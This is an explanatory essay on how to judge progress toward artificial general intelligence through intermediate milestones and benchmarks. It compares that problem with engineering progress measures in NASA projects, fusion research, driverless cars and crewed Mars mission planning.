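# Intermediate milestones as a measure of progress toward artificial general intelligence

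## What is an intermediate milestone, and what is it for?

An intermediate milestone is a checkable achievement that people take as a sign of progress toward a larger goal they have not yet reached. For anyone who wants to land a crew on Mars, launching a satellite is one such milestone. For researchers who hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, a program that recognises the objects in a photograph has been another. People can check whether a rocket reached orbit or a program distinguished a dog from a wolf, even though they cannot directly measure how near either goal is.

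The two pairs look alike, although critics object that engineers understand a Mars flight far better than anyone understands intelligence. In both, the *goal* is what people ultimately want, and the milestone is something they can observe sooner. The milestone is often also a *proxy*, an easily measured substitute for what people want to know, as a bar exam is for the ability to practise law. AI researchers usually compare systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A milestone can be a particular benchmark score or an event with no score, such as a robot doing the washing in a stranger's house.

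### Three kinds of milestone

Some milestones are finished parts of the goal. A life-support system that has kept people alive for two years, and that will fly on the Mars ship unchanged, leaves one job fewer to do. Counting progress this way requires a decomposition, which is a list of the parts that together make up the goal. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers such a list for AGI. It divides human cognition into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score, and places image recognition within visual processing. On this scheme photo recognition is a finished part, but a small one, since it is one of several items under one of the four headings that share the visual processing score. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) accepts that people may have ideas about which capabilities are necessary, but doubts that anyone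 will be able to check them off one by one.

Other milestones demonstrate that a method works. The launch of the first satellite showed that a rocket could put an object into orbit, although the satellite was not a component of any Mars ship. How useful that lesson was for reaching Mars depended on how much of the method would carry over to heavier loads and longer flights. Many researchers likewise read the success of photo recognition mainly as evidence about a way of building programs that learn from examples.

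A milestone can also be a threshold on a continuous scale. One such scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, cites an estimate by the research organisation METR of nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. One working day would be a natural milestone on this scale, though nothing special happens to a system as it passes eight hours. A scale also registers progress between milestones, so people can see how fast systems are improving as well as when they pass a milestone. It does not by itself show which point on it corresponds to artificial general intelligence, or whether any point does.

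One achievement can belong to more than one of these kinds, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree because they classify it differently. For example, someone who regards photo recognition as a finished part of AGI will ask which parts remain, while someone who regards it as a demonstration of a method will ask whether the same method works on something unlike photographs.

### Four uses

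The simplest use of milestones is to make progress visible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that without empirical grounding, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to write effective rules. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), Steve Newman argues that choosing milestones in advance helps people tell which of AI companies' constant announcements reflect real advances.

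Milestones also direct effort. Newman's examples are X Prizes and Grand Challenges, public competitions that get many teams working on one hard problem. Companies also set targets for themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target date of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first target.

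Investors can tie payments to milestones, as prizes do. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. GeekWire reported that Amazon could pay the other $35 billion at any time, but would have to pay it if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, a term the public version of the filing does not define. Amazon had paid the full sum by the end of July, before OpenAI had listed, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. The payments alone don't show whether OpenAI passed the undisclosed milestone or Amazon chose to pay early. A milestone can therefore govern payments between two parties without adding to what the public knows about progress.

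An older contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI itself as the trigger. From 2019, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. The two companies removed that clause on 27 April 2026, according to the essay *Why there is no AGI*, and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032, which is much harder to dispute.

The remaining use of milestones is to give warning. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which observable events should make them reassess their plans. Their examples include an AI system completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If such an event occurred, planners who had assumed that AGI was far off would have to revisit that assumption. A warning has to come early, and some milestones that are good for other purposes come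 too late. For instance, Newman suggests watching for AI that displaces people in a particular job, but concedes that in many jobs regulation and general friction will delay this until well after AI can do the work.

These uses can interfere with each other. A benchmark that directs effort gives developers a reason to tune their systems to it, which makes the score a worse measure of anything else. Sarma and colleagues list this pressure among the reasons benchmarks decay, along with contamination, in which test questions leak into training data. They find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

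### Progress toward which AGI?

There is no agreed point at which AGI would count as achieved, whereas there is little doubt about what would count as success for a crewed Mars mission. Whether an achievement is a step toward AGI therefore depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions from the forecasting literature and the industry. Three of them matter most for milestones.

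The definition of AGI closest to the ordinary meaning of the words takes human cognition as its standard. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill, and they measure this by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%, and gave both zero for long-term storage of new memories. The Google DeepMind paper also starts from the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

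The economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but does not define the term.

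Another definition sets the threshold at a system that can automate all or nearly all AI research and development. The reason for focusing on this work is that automating it could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.

Suppose a robot can walk into a house it has never seen, find the washing machine and do the laundry. Under the charter's definition this is modest progress, because people pay for such work and the charter makes no exception for physical labour. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators. The robot's vision or planning might earn points on their tests, but its skill in handling laundry would earn none. The robot is also almost irrelevant to someone waiting for AI to automate AI research. OpenAI's research intern, by contrast, bears directly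 on the automation of research but covers a small slice of economically valuable work. It earns nothing as such on the cognitive scale, which also excludes specialised professional know-how.

Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) groups definitions by what they count as an achievement. He then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under each group, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so the details may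 change when others repeat the exercise. The result would still depend on the definition, because more data on how many tasks a system can do would not establish how efficiently it learns.

Some critics conclude that AI progress should not be measured against AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold, and expect the effects of AI to depend on its slow spread through the economy (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Even if they are right, smaller and more concrete achievements could still be worth tracking for their own sake.

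### What makes a milestone good

Newman sets out four requirements. Ideally, a milestone should

1. have a clear and unambiguous definition, and be straightforward to evaluate;
2. indicate real impact on the economy and society;
3. bear directly on the question of interest, and not on a proxy that is easier to test;
4. leave no room for degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording and miss the point.

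The "research intern" milestone shows how much wording matters. OpenAI defines it as a system that, under human direction, completes clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition and its own measurements, the company met its target. The forecasting company FutureSearch was tracking a stricter milestone, and gave OpenAI's announcement only a 43% chance of meeting it, largely because it required the system to be "autonomous". According to OpenAI's own data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over the preceding six months.

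Proxies fail differently, because an AI can pass a test without having the other abilities that people who pass it tend to have. Newman notes that GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory, sustained reasoning and factual reliability that a practising lawyer needs. Making the test more realistic helps less than one might hope. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval from job tasks across the US economy, with the help of hundreds of experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it soon after the benchmark's release, but the research group Epoch AI observed that the economic effects of AI remained muted.

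A milestone can be met by a degenerate solution, one that lacks the abilities the milestone was meant to test. Newman's example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, aphorisms, poems and imagined conversations by a computer program, Racter, published in 1984. Anyone who had chosen "an AI publishes a work of fiction" as a milestone would have had to count it as met that year. Yet Racter was a simple, special-purpose program with none of the abilities that writing normally demands, and Newman thinks the book drew attention only because a computer had written it. Every milestone of the form "an AI does this for the first time" is open to the same problem, because a first instance may be a fluke or a stunt. The usual remedy is to require repeated success, on terms that would impress people who did not know a machine was involved.

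A subtler failure affects a milestone that Newman otherwise likes, the percentage of a software project's open issues that an AI can resolve. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, keep a public list of "issues", meaning faults to fix and features to add. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, had 1,654 open issues when Newman wrote. They ranged from a typo in a message to work that would take experts several years. The percentage resolved seems an excellent measure because it is clear and graded, and the tasks are real work.

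But the pool of open issues changes as AI improves. Suppose a project has 1,000 open issues and a new AI system can resolve 300 of them. The system scores 30% on release, but once the maintainers have used it to resolve those 300, it scores zero on the remaining 700. A better system that can resolve 210 of the 700 also scores 30%, until the maintainers use it. The percentage therefore stays near zero most of the time, however capable AI becomes, because the issues still open are the ones current AI cannot resolve.

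Newman considers two fixes. The first is to freeze today's list and test every later system on it, but then there would be no maintainers to judge the solutions as they would have at the time, and the answers may leak into training data. The second, which he credits to David Glazer, is to measure the share of closed issues that AI resolved without human help. That share can rise over the years, but it is a noisy, lagging measure of all the AI tools in general use and cannot assess a particular new system.

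The same thing happens with any measure defined as a share of the work still left for people. Freelance marketplaces will stop listing jobs that AI does cheaply, and job descriptions will shift toward tasks it does badly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort. Counting the work that AI does avoids the problem of a shrinking pool, but the result is again hard to interpret. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

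Newman's second requirement, real economic impact, pushes milestones toward this trap because people hand valuable work to machines as soon as they can. He thought only two of the ten or so milestones he proposed met every condition, a top result in the Putnam competition (a mathematics exam for university students) and the laundry robot. Including the Putnam is generous, since a timed exam with set questions is the sort of proxy he warns against. The laundry robot has a better case because it must work in a real house that its developers have not seen, and washing clothes doesn't change how quickly people dirty them.

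## How do engineers measure progress toward a distant goal?

Newman's requirements apply to one milestone at a time. The manager of a large engineering project has hundreds of milestones and needs to combine them into an estimate of how much of the job remains. The better people understand the goal, the better that estimate can be. Someone building a spacecraft to an approved design can list everything that has to exist before launch. Fusion researchers can't yet list every part of a working power station, but they know which physical quantities have to rise, and roughly how far. The teams that set out to build driverless cars had neither such a list nor such a quantity, and they learned much of what driving involves by putting cars on the road.

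### Projects with a complete list of parts

NASA requires each of its projects to have a work breakdown structure (WBS), which divides the project into parts, arranged like a family tree. NASA's *WBS Handbook* puts the whole project at the top and the major systems on the level below. Each system then divides into subsystems, components and documents, until each piece of work is small enough for a manager to assign, schedule and budget. The team decides in advance what will count as finishing each piece, so that somebody can check later.

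Work missing from the structure is not part of the project, and once managers have approved the structure, nobody may change it without formal permission, so the total is fixed at any given moment. To find gaps, the handbook also recommends drawing a grid with the project's requirements along one side and the pieces of work along the other. If a requirement has no mark against it, someone has left work out. The grid cannot reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of, though, and even a good structure is vague about the later years. Near-term work goes into "work packages", such as a particular test or set of drawings, while distant work goes into "planning packages", which have a budget but little detail.

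Some of the parts may depend on technology that nobody has flown. NASA rates such technology on a scale of readiness levels. The scale had seven levels when NASA introduced it in the 1980s and has had nine since 1995, according to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*. The table paraphrases NASA's current hardware definitions from *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

| Level | What developers have achieved |
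|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have published the basic principles |
| 2 | Someone has described a practical use, which is still speculative |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the critical function |
| 4 | A rough version of a component works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A better version works in a simulation of the real environment |
| 6 | A prototype that deals with the critical problems of scale works in a relevant environment |
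| 7 | Such a prototype works in the actual environment, for example in space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
| 9 | The system has worked on a real mission |

A readiness level records what people have demonstrated and under what conditions. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, applies the scale strictly. A system rates no higher than its least ready part, so one component at level 2 puts the whole spacecraft at level 2. If every part rates highly but nobody has run them together, the system rates lower than its parts. Proven hardware also loses its rating when engineers use it in a new design or environment. A radio that has flown successfully for years drops from level 9 to level 5, at least until someone shows that the change doesn't matter.

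Hendrycks and colleagues take an average rather than a minimum, so GPT-5 could earn more than half the marks despite its zero for long-term memory. Under NASA's rule, that zero would have set the rating for the whole system. The minimum is the right choice for a spacecraft, because an excellent engine cannot make up for missing life support. It is much less clear whether a mind's strengths can compensate for its gaps.

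Readiness levels do not measure distance either. The step from level 3 to level 4 might take months for one technology and decades for another. *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* (Mankins, 1998) therefore proposed a companion scale for how hard the remaining research is likely to be, and NASA's assessments now include a separate judgement of difficulty. That judgement is a forecast, so it lacks the readiness level's main advantage of describing something people have already done.

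Managers use a method called earned value to express progress as a percentage. Each piece of work has a budget, and the project "earns" that amount when the team finishes the piece, whatever it actually cost. NASA notes that the unit can be dollars or any other countable unit, such as hours of labour.

Suppose a project has a total budget of 100 units. The plan called for the team to have finished work worth 40 by now. It has finished work worth 30 and has spent 45 doing so. The standard formulas, from GAO's *Analyze Performance* and GAO's *Project Future Performance*, two chapters of guidance by the US Government Accountability Office, give:

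- percent complete = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%
- schedule index = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75
- cost index = 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67
- forecast total cost = 45 + (100 − 30) ÷ (30/45) = 150

The team has done three quarters of the work it planned to do by now, and each unit of money has bought two thirds of a unit of work. At that rate, the remaining 70 units of work will cost 105, bringing the total to 150. The project is 30% complete, but someone who looked only at spending might think it was nearly half done, because 45% of the budget is gone.

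The forecast of 150 is closer to a best case than to a central estimate. GAO cites research showing that once a project is 20% complete, its cost index seldom changes by as much as 10%, and that it usually gets worse. Using the product of the two indexes, which is 0.5 here, gives a more pessimistic forecast of 185 for the total cost. To finish within the original budget, the team would have to do 70 units of work with the 55 units of money it has left, which requires an efficiency of 1.27, compared with 0.67 so far.

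These figures can mislead. The schedule index always returns to 1.0 at the end of a project, however late, because by then the team has done all the planned work. The data may also be wrong. When GAO examined 17 months of reports from two contractors on the James Webb Space Telescope, it found negative amounts of completed work, tasks performed but never scheduled, and cost forecasts more optimistic than the contractors' record justified.

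An incomplete list causes a more serious error. Suppose the engineers in the example discover 60 units of necessary work that nobody had listed. The total rises to 160, and completion falls from 30% to 19%, even though the finished work is still finished. The forecast cost rises from 150 to 240. Yet the cost index is still 0.67, and the schedule index is still 0.75 if none of the new work would have been due by now. Both indexes measure how well the team is doing the work it knows about. The percentage also depends on the total amount of work, so its accuracy depends on how complete the list is.

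### Fusion and the triple product

Nuclear fusion releases energy by merging light nuclei. Nobody has yet built a fusion power station, so any list of its parts is provisional. But since the 1950s, researchers have had a figure of merit, a single physical quantity that shows how far the technology has come. It derives from conditions that the physicist J. D. Lawson worked out in 1955. Its usual form is the *triple product* of the fuel's density (*n*), temperature (*T*), and confinement time (*τ*), a measure of how long the fuel holds its heat.

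The reason for multiplying these three quantities is fairly simple. Fusion heats the fuel at a rate proportional to *n*², because each nucleus needs another to merge with. The fuel also loses energy by radiation at a rate proportional to *n*². The net heating is therefore *n*²*G*(*T*), where *G* depends only on temperature. The fuel contains thermal energy of 3*nT* per unit of volume and leaks it over a time *τ*, so the leak is 3*nT*/*τ*. To keep itself hot, the fuel needs *n*²*G*(*T*) to be at least as large as the leak, which rearranges to:

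*nTτ* ≥ 3*T*² / *G*(*T*)

The right-hand side depends only on temperature. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) shows that for the usual fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, *G* is negative below about 50 million degrees. The fuel then radiates energy faster than it heats itself, and no density or confinement time can make up for the loss. Above that temperature, designers can trade density against confinement time. Machines called tokamaks hold low-density fuel in a magnetic field for a second or so, while laser facilities compress a pellet to very high density for a tiny fraction of a second.

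One scale can therefore compare very different machines, and it shows decades of rapid progress. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) starts its data with the ZETA machine, which reached 9 × 10¹⁴ in the field's usual units in 1957. The Soviet T-3 tokamak reached 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969, and the American TFTR reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995. The figure rose almost 900,000-fold in 38 years, doubling about every two years.

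No tokamak has since beaten TFTR's record on this measure. Two new ones, SPARC and ITER, should exceed it eight- or ninefold if they meet their projections for 2027 and 2039. If the earlier trend had continued, tokamaks would have reached such values by about 2001. The figure of merit was accurate throughout, but the trend gave a poor forecast because the next step required much larger or more advanced machines that take decades to fund and build.

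The triple product also misses some kinds of progress. TFTR set its record partly by running at exceptionally high temperatures, above the range in which a higher triple product reliably means more energy. The European tokamak JET achieved a better energy gain in 1997 without a record triple product. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, aimed to produce longer pulses and prepare for ITER. They set records for the total energy released in one experiment, but they appear as a decline on a chart of triple products.

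Laser fusion researchers have had to replace the triple product with another measure. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires its laser into a small metal can. The can fills with X-rays, which blast away the outside of a fuel capsule and drive the rest inward. In August 2021, the fuel began to heat itself enough for the burn to spread. In the best shots since then, the burning fuel has blown itself apart sooner, which shortens *τ*, so the triple product has fallen as the energy released has risen. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's line on their chart at the 2021 shot and turn to energy gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy the laser delivers to the target.

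By that measure, NIF passed 1 in December 2022, with a gain of 1.5. This was the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than reached the target. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) dates the record to 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13. The laboratory still gave 8.6 megajoules as the record in March 2026.

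The gain of a fusion shot depends on which energy input the output is compared with. *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, in Physics Today, gives figures that put the gain of the 2022 shot at about 10 relative to the energy that reached the fuel capsule, 1.5 relative to the laser energy, and 0.01 relative to electricity from the grid. The laser needs about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so a gain above 1 relative to the laser energy does not mean that the facility produces more energy than it uses. The record shot of 2025 returned about 3% of the electricity.

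Much of the shortfall comes from the laser, which turns less than 1% of its electricity into light on the target. With the same fusion output, a 10% efficient laser would have raised the return on the record shot from 3% to about 41%. A laser power station would still need a much higher gain, probably about 100 over laser energy according to Wurzel and Hsu, compared with about 20 for magnetic machines. In *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), NIF's director said the facility's next upgrade should bring yields above 30 megajoules from a 2.6-megajoule laser, a gain of about 12, starting in 2032. He also reported that damage to the optics had forced the facility to limit the laser temporarily to 1.9 megajoules, less than it used for the record. The NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, approved the upgrade to help assess and modernise the weapons stockpile,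 not to produce power.

Early estimates of what fusion would take were far too low, even though physicists understood the basic reaction. In the 1960s John Nuckolls, who later became Livermore's director, used a pencil and a one-dimensional model to predict that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. It took two million, according to the current director, Kim Budil, who described the prediction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Researchers learned more from each larger laser about why the conditions for fusion were so hard to create.

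The approach with the best figure won't necessarily reach the goal first. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements, alongside economics and social acceptance. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower demonstrated triple products because they expect those designs to be easier to turn into a plant that people will pay for and accept.

### Driverless cars and the work nobody had listed

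In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered little more than seven miles of a course about 140 miles long. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town with moving traffic, and six teams finished. Judged by these races, driverless cars went from completing about 5% of a desert course to completing all of one in less than two years, and then managed a harder task.

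Sixteen years after the 2007 race, self-driving cars were still not ready for general use. Newman took them as his main example in *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. He was puzzled that they were far behind schedule despite astounding progress. Vehicles from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and its rival Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. He argues that the full extent of some problems becomes clear only gradually, as people solve one part and discover how much more there is.

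Many of the difficulties of self-driving were obvious in advance, such as snow, potholes, road works and police directing traffic. But Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or that one of Cruise's cars would drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete. He argues that developers had to meet these difficulties in order. A car must be able to stay in its lane before it can go out on the roads, where its developers would learn about windblown rubbish, and it must cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet many fire engines. Careful planning in 2007 therefore could not have produced the full list.

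He sees the same pattern in the search for a cure for cancer. Researchers first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells. They then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, because cancer is many diseases. Next they had to work out how to spare healthy tissue, get drugs inside solid tumours and stop tumours from mutating. Patients now have treatments that would have seemed miraculous in the 1970s, but cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

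The earned-value example shows how a team can make real progress without getting closer to finishing. A team that has finished 30 units out of 100, and then discovers another 60, must finish 18 more just to get back to 30%. If discoveries keep coming at that rate, the team can work well for years and report the same percentage every time. Newman concludes that forecasts extrapolated from current abilities will tend to be too optimistic.

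Waymo's record since then complicates Newman's argument. Its driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the company has found that they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo got through enough of the long list of difficulties to run a large service. The delay still fits Newman's account, since the people who expected driverless cars soon after 2007 were wrong by more than a decade. But his argument gave no way to tell, in 2023, whether the remaining list was short or long. Companies were dropping out and cars were driving into fire scenes, as would have been expected in either case.

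A better guide might have been how many new *kinds* of failure appeared per million miles driven. If that rate falls even as the cars move into new cities and worse weather, there are probably few kinds left to find. The companies could judge this better than the public because they had the detailed records.

Waymo also succeeded at a narrower task than driving anywhere a person can. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Newman had listed both construction and police directing traffic as known difficulties three years earlier, so the company had left known work unfinished rather than discovered new work. An observer who counts only city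 rides would have no reason to include this unfinished work.

By 2026, driverless cars had a figure of merit that they lacked in 2007, the number of injury crashes per mile compared with human drivers. Like the gain of a fusion shot, it measures only part of the goal. Waymo said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected its crash rate, but they were serious enough for a regulator to act.

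Newman wrote about cars to make a point about AGI, which he then expected to take decades. He argued that a new employee could have done the tests AI was passing in 2023 within five minutes of arriving, because they required no background knowledge of the job and no long process of drafting and revision. He inferred that these successes were one success repeated, and did not extend to work requiring memory and sustained effort. AI has since become much better at sustained effort, judging by METR's time horizons, but it still lacked long-term memory when Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5. Newman had identified real work that remained, but as with the cars, he could not tell how long each part would take.

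## How far toward Mars does a satellite launch take you?

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles about 250 miles up, while Mars never comes closer than about 36 million miles, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Getting to Orbit and the Rocket Equation*. The launch therefore covers less than a thousandth of one per cent of the distance to Mars, but well over half of the journey by the measure rocket engineers use.

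### Adding up the changes of speed

Engineers measure the difficulty of a manoeuvre by its *delta-v* (Δ*v*), the change in velocity that the rocket's engines must supply. Distance matters much less, because a spacecraft coasts for most of its journey. A ship in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s and keeps that speed with its engines off, since there is almost no air to slow it. According to Mars Society of Canada's *Rocket Physics* (2021), one more burn of about 3.7 km/s would put it on a 250-day path to Mars.

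Getting into orbit takes more than 7.8 km/s, because a rocket uses part of its thrust to hold itself up. Shortt (2017), writing for the Planetary Society, notes that a rocket loses more speed this way than to air resistance. With these losses included, reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, according to the online guide *∆v as Mission Budget*. The guide lists about 3.6 km/s for the burn to Mars, close to the Canadian figure. A satellite launch therefore covers 9.4 ÷ (9.4 + 3.6), or 72%, of the delta-v needed to set out for Mars. Entering orbit around Mars takes roughly another 2 km/s, which lowers the share to 63%.

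So a satellite launch is real progress toward Mars, unlike the proverbial monkey's progress toward the Moon when it climbs a tree. But 72% makes the rest of the trip look too easy. A rocket has to carry the propellant for its later burns through all the earlier ones, so each extra kilometre per second multiplies the mass it needs at the start. The rocket equation expresses this:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = e^(Δ*v* / *v*ₑ)

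Here *m*₀ is the mass before the burn, *m*₁ is the mass after it, and *v*ₑ is the exhaust speed. The table assumes an exhaust speed of about 3.2 km/s, from an exercise in the university textbook chapter *Worked Examples*.

| Destination | Extra delta-v (km/s) | Running total (km/s) | Starting mass for each kilogram delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 9.4 | 9.4 | 19 kg |
| On course for Mars | 3.6 | 13.0 | 59 kg |
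| Orbit around Mars | 2.0 | 15.0 | 111 kg |

Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes 19 kg on the launch pad, and putting a kilogram on course for Mars takes 59 kg. Measured by starting mass, the satellite launch is only about a third of the way to departure. Both this figure and the 72% are correct, and they differ because each leg adds to the total delta-v but multiplies the starting mass.

The "delivered" mass in the table includes empty tanks and engines, which the textbook exercise assumes make up 6% of a fuelled rocket's mass, not counting its payload. A single-stage rocket built that way couldn't reach orbit even with no payload. To gain 9.4 km/s, it would have to get down to 5.2% of its starting mass, which is less than the mass of its own structure. Engineers get around this by building rockets in stages and dropping each stage when it is empty.

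### What a crew needs besides speed

The first satellite, Sputnik 1, weighed 84 kg. A ship that carries people to Mars will weigh hundreds of tonnes, but each leg of the trip requires much the same delta-v whatever the payload. Measuring progress by delta-v therefore gives a launch vehicle that can lift 84 kg as much credit as one that can lift a hundred tonnes.

Landing also gets harder as weight increases. The heaviest object anyone has landed on Mars is NASA's Perseverance rover, at about one tonne, and a crewed lander would weigh tens of tonnes. NASA's *Round-Trip Mars Mission Mass Challenges* (2023) adds that robots can fly straight from interplanetary space to the surface because they tolerate stronger forces than people do and because they don't need to meet another ship in orbit first.

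Every robotic Mars mission so far has been one-way. Bringing a crew home takes more than double the energy, because the outward trip must also carry the propellant for leaving Mars. The NASA paper measures this effect with a "gear ratio", the extra starting mass needed for each extra kilogram of payload. In its examples, which start from an Earth orbit that stretches as far as the Moon, a single vehicle needs about 10.6 kg of propellant for every kilogram that completes an 1,100-day round trip, and about 34.4 kg for an 850-day trip. Making the return propellant on Mars would help, but a rocket would first have to carry the equipment there. Planners therefore usually divide the job among several vehicles and send some of them ahead.

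The slower trip needs less propellant because the ship waits at Mars, for 300 days or more, until the planets line up for an efficient return. But a longer trip also exposes the crew to radiation for longer. The only people to have travelled beyond low orbit, on the Apollo and Artemis flights, were away for less than two weeks at a time. Engineers have to trade radiation exposure against propellant, so they can't work through the requirements one at a time.

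A long mission also requires reliability that a launch, with its few minutes of powered flight, barely tests. The Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov made the longest single spaceflight, 437 days in 1994–95, and supply ships visited the space station during his stay. A Mars crew would be away more than twice as long without such deliveries. Suppose their ship has 100 essential systems and no spares. If each system has a 99% chance of lasting the whole trip, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising each system's chance to 99.9% increases the overall chance to 90%.

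### From Sputnik to Apollo

Sputnik 1 reached orbit on 4 October 1957 and showed that people on the ground could track a satellite and pick up its signal. Soviet engineers had built it quickly as a substitute for a heavier scientific satellite that was running late. No programme to land on the Moon existed at the time, so people came to see Sputnik as a step toward a landing only in hindsight.

NASA's Mercury flights, from 1961 to 1963, tested whether a person could work in space and come back alive. Some doctors feared that weightless astronauts would be unable to swallow. John Glenn circled the Earth three times in February 1962, and Gordon Cooper stayed in orbit for 34 hours the following year.

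In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon. The United States had only 15 minutes of experience with people in space, but planners could now work backwards from the goal. In 1962 NASA decided that a small lander would separate from the main ship in lunar orbit, go down to the surface and then rejoin it. The heavy equipment for the journey home could stay in orbit, which saved a great deal of mass because of the rocket equation. The plan also required two spacecraft to find each other and dock near the Moon, which nobody had done even near the Earth.

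The Gemini programme of 1965–66 tested that requirement and several others:

- Gemini VII kept two people in orbit for 14 days, longer than a Moon trip would last.
- Gemini VI-A met it there, and the two craft flew within a few feet of each other.
- Gemini VIII made the first docking, although a faulty thruster then set the craft spinning and the crew had to come home early.
- Gemini XII showed that an astronaut could do useful work outside the craft.

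Working outside the spacecraft took several attempts. Earlier spacewalkers had become exhausted and overheated, because a weightless person who pushes on a tool drifts away from it. NASA added handholds and foot restraints and trained Buzz Aldrin underwater before he flew on Gemini XII. Spacewalking had been a goal from the start, but NASA had not expected staying in place to be so difficult.

Each Apollo flight then added one or two untested steps. Apollo 7 tested the main ship in Earth orbit in October 1968, and Apollo 8 took people around the Moon that December. Apollo 9 tested the lander near the Earth, Apollo 10 took it to within about 15 km of the Moon's surface, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

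Observers could tell what each of these flights contributed because they knew what the Moon landing required. Gemini VII's 14 days in space fully met the programme's endurance requirement, but they are a little over 1% of the length of an 1,100-day Mars mission.

### Crewed Mars plans in late 2026

After the Moon landing, Mars looked like the next step. In 1969 a government task group proposed sending people there in the 1980s, according to ECOticias' *NASA still has no year for the first human Mars landing* (2026). The proposal depended on space stations and a lunar base that the government never approved on that schedule. NASA still gives no date. It now publishes an "architecture" describing the systems a mission would need, but Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026) reports that the agency does not regard this as a mission or a flight schedule.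 NASA has chosen nuclear fission as the main power source, but it has not decided the crew size, whether one vehicle should land and take off, or where the propellant for take-off will come from. Nobody has launched anything from the surface of Mars into orbit.

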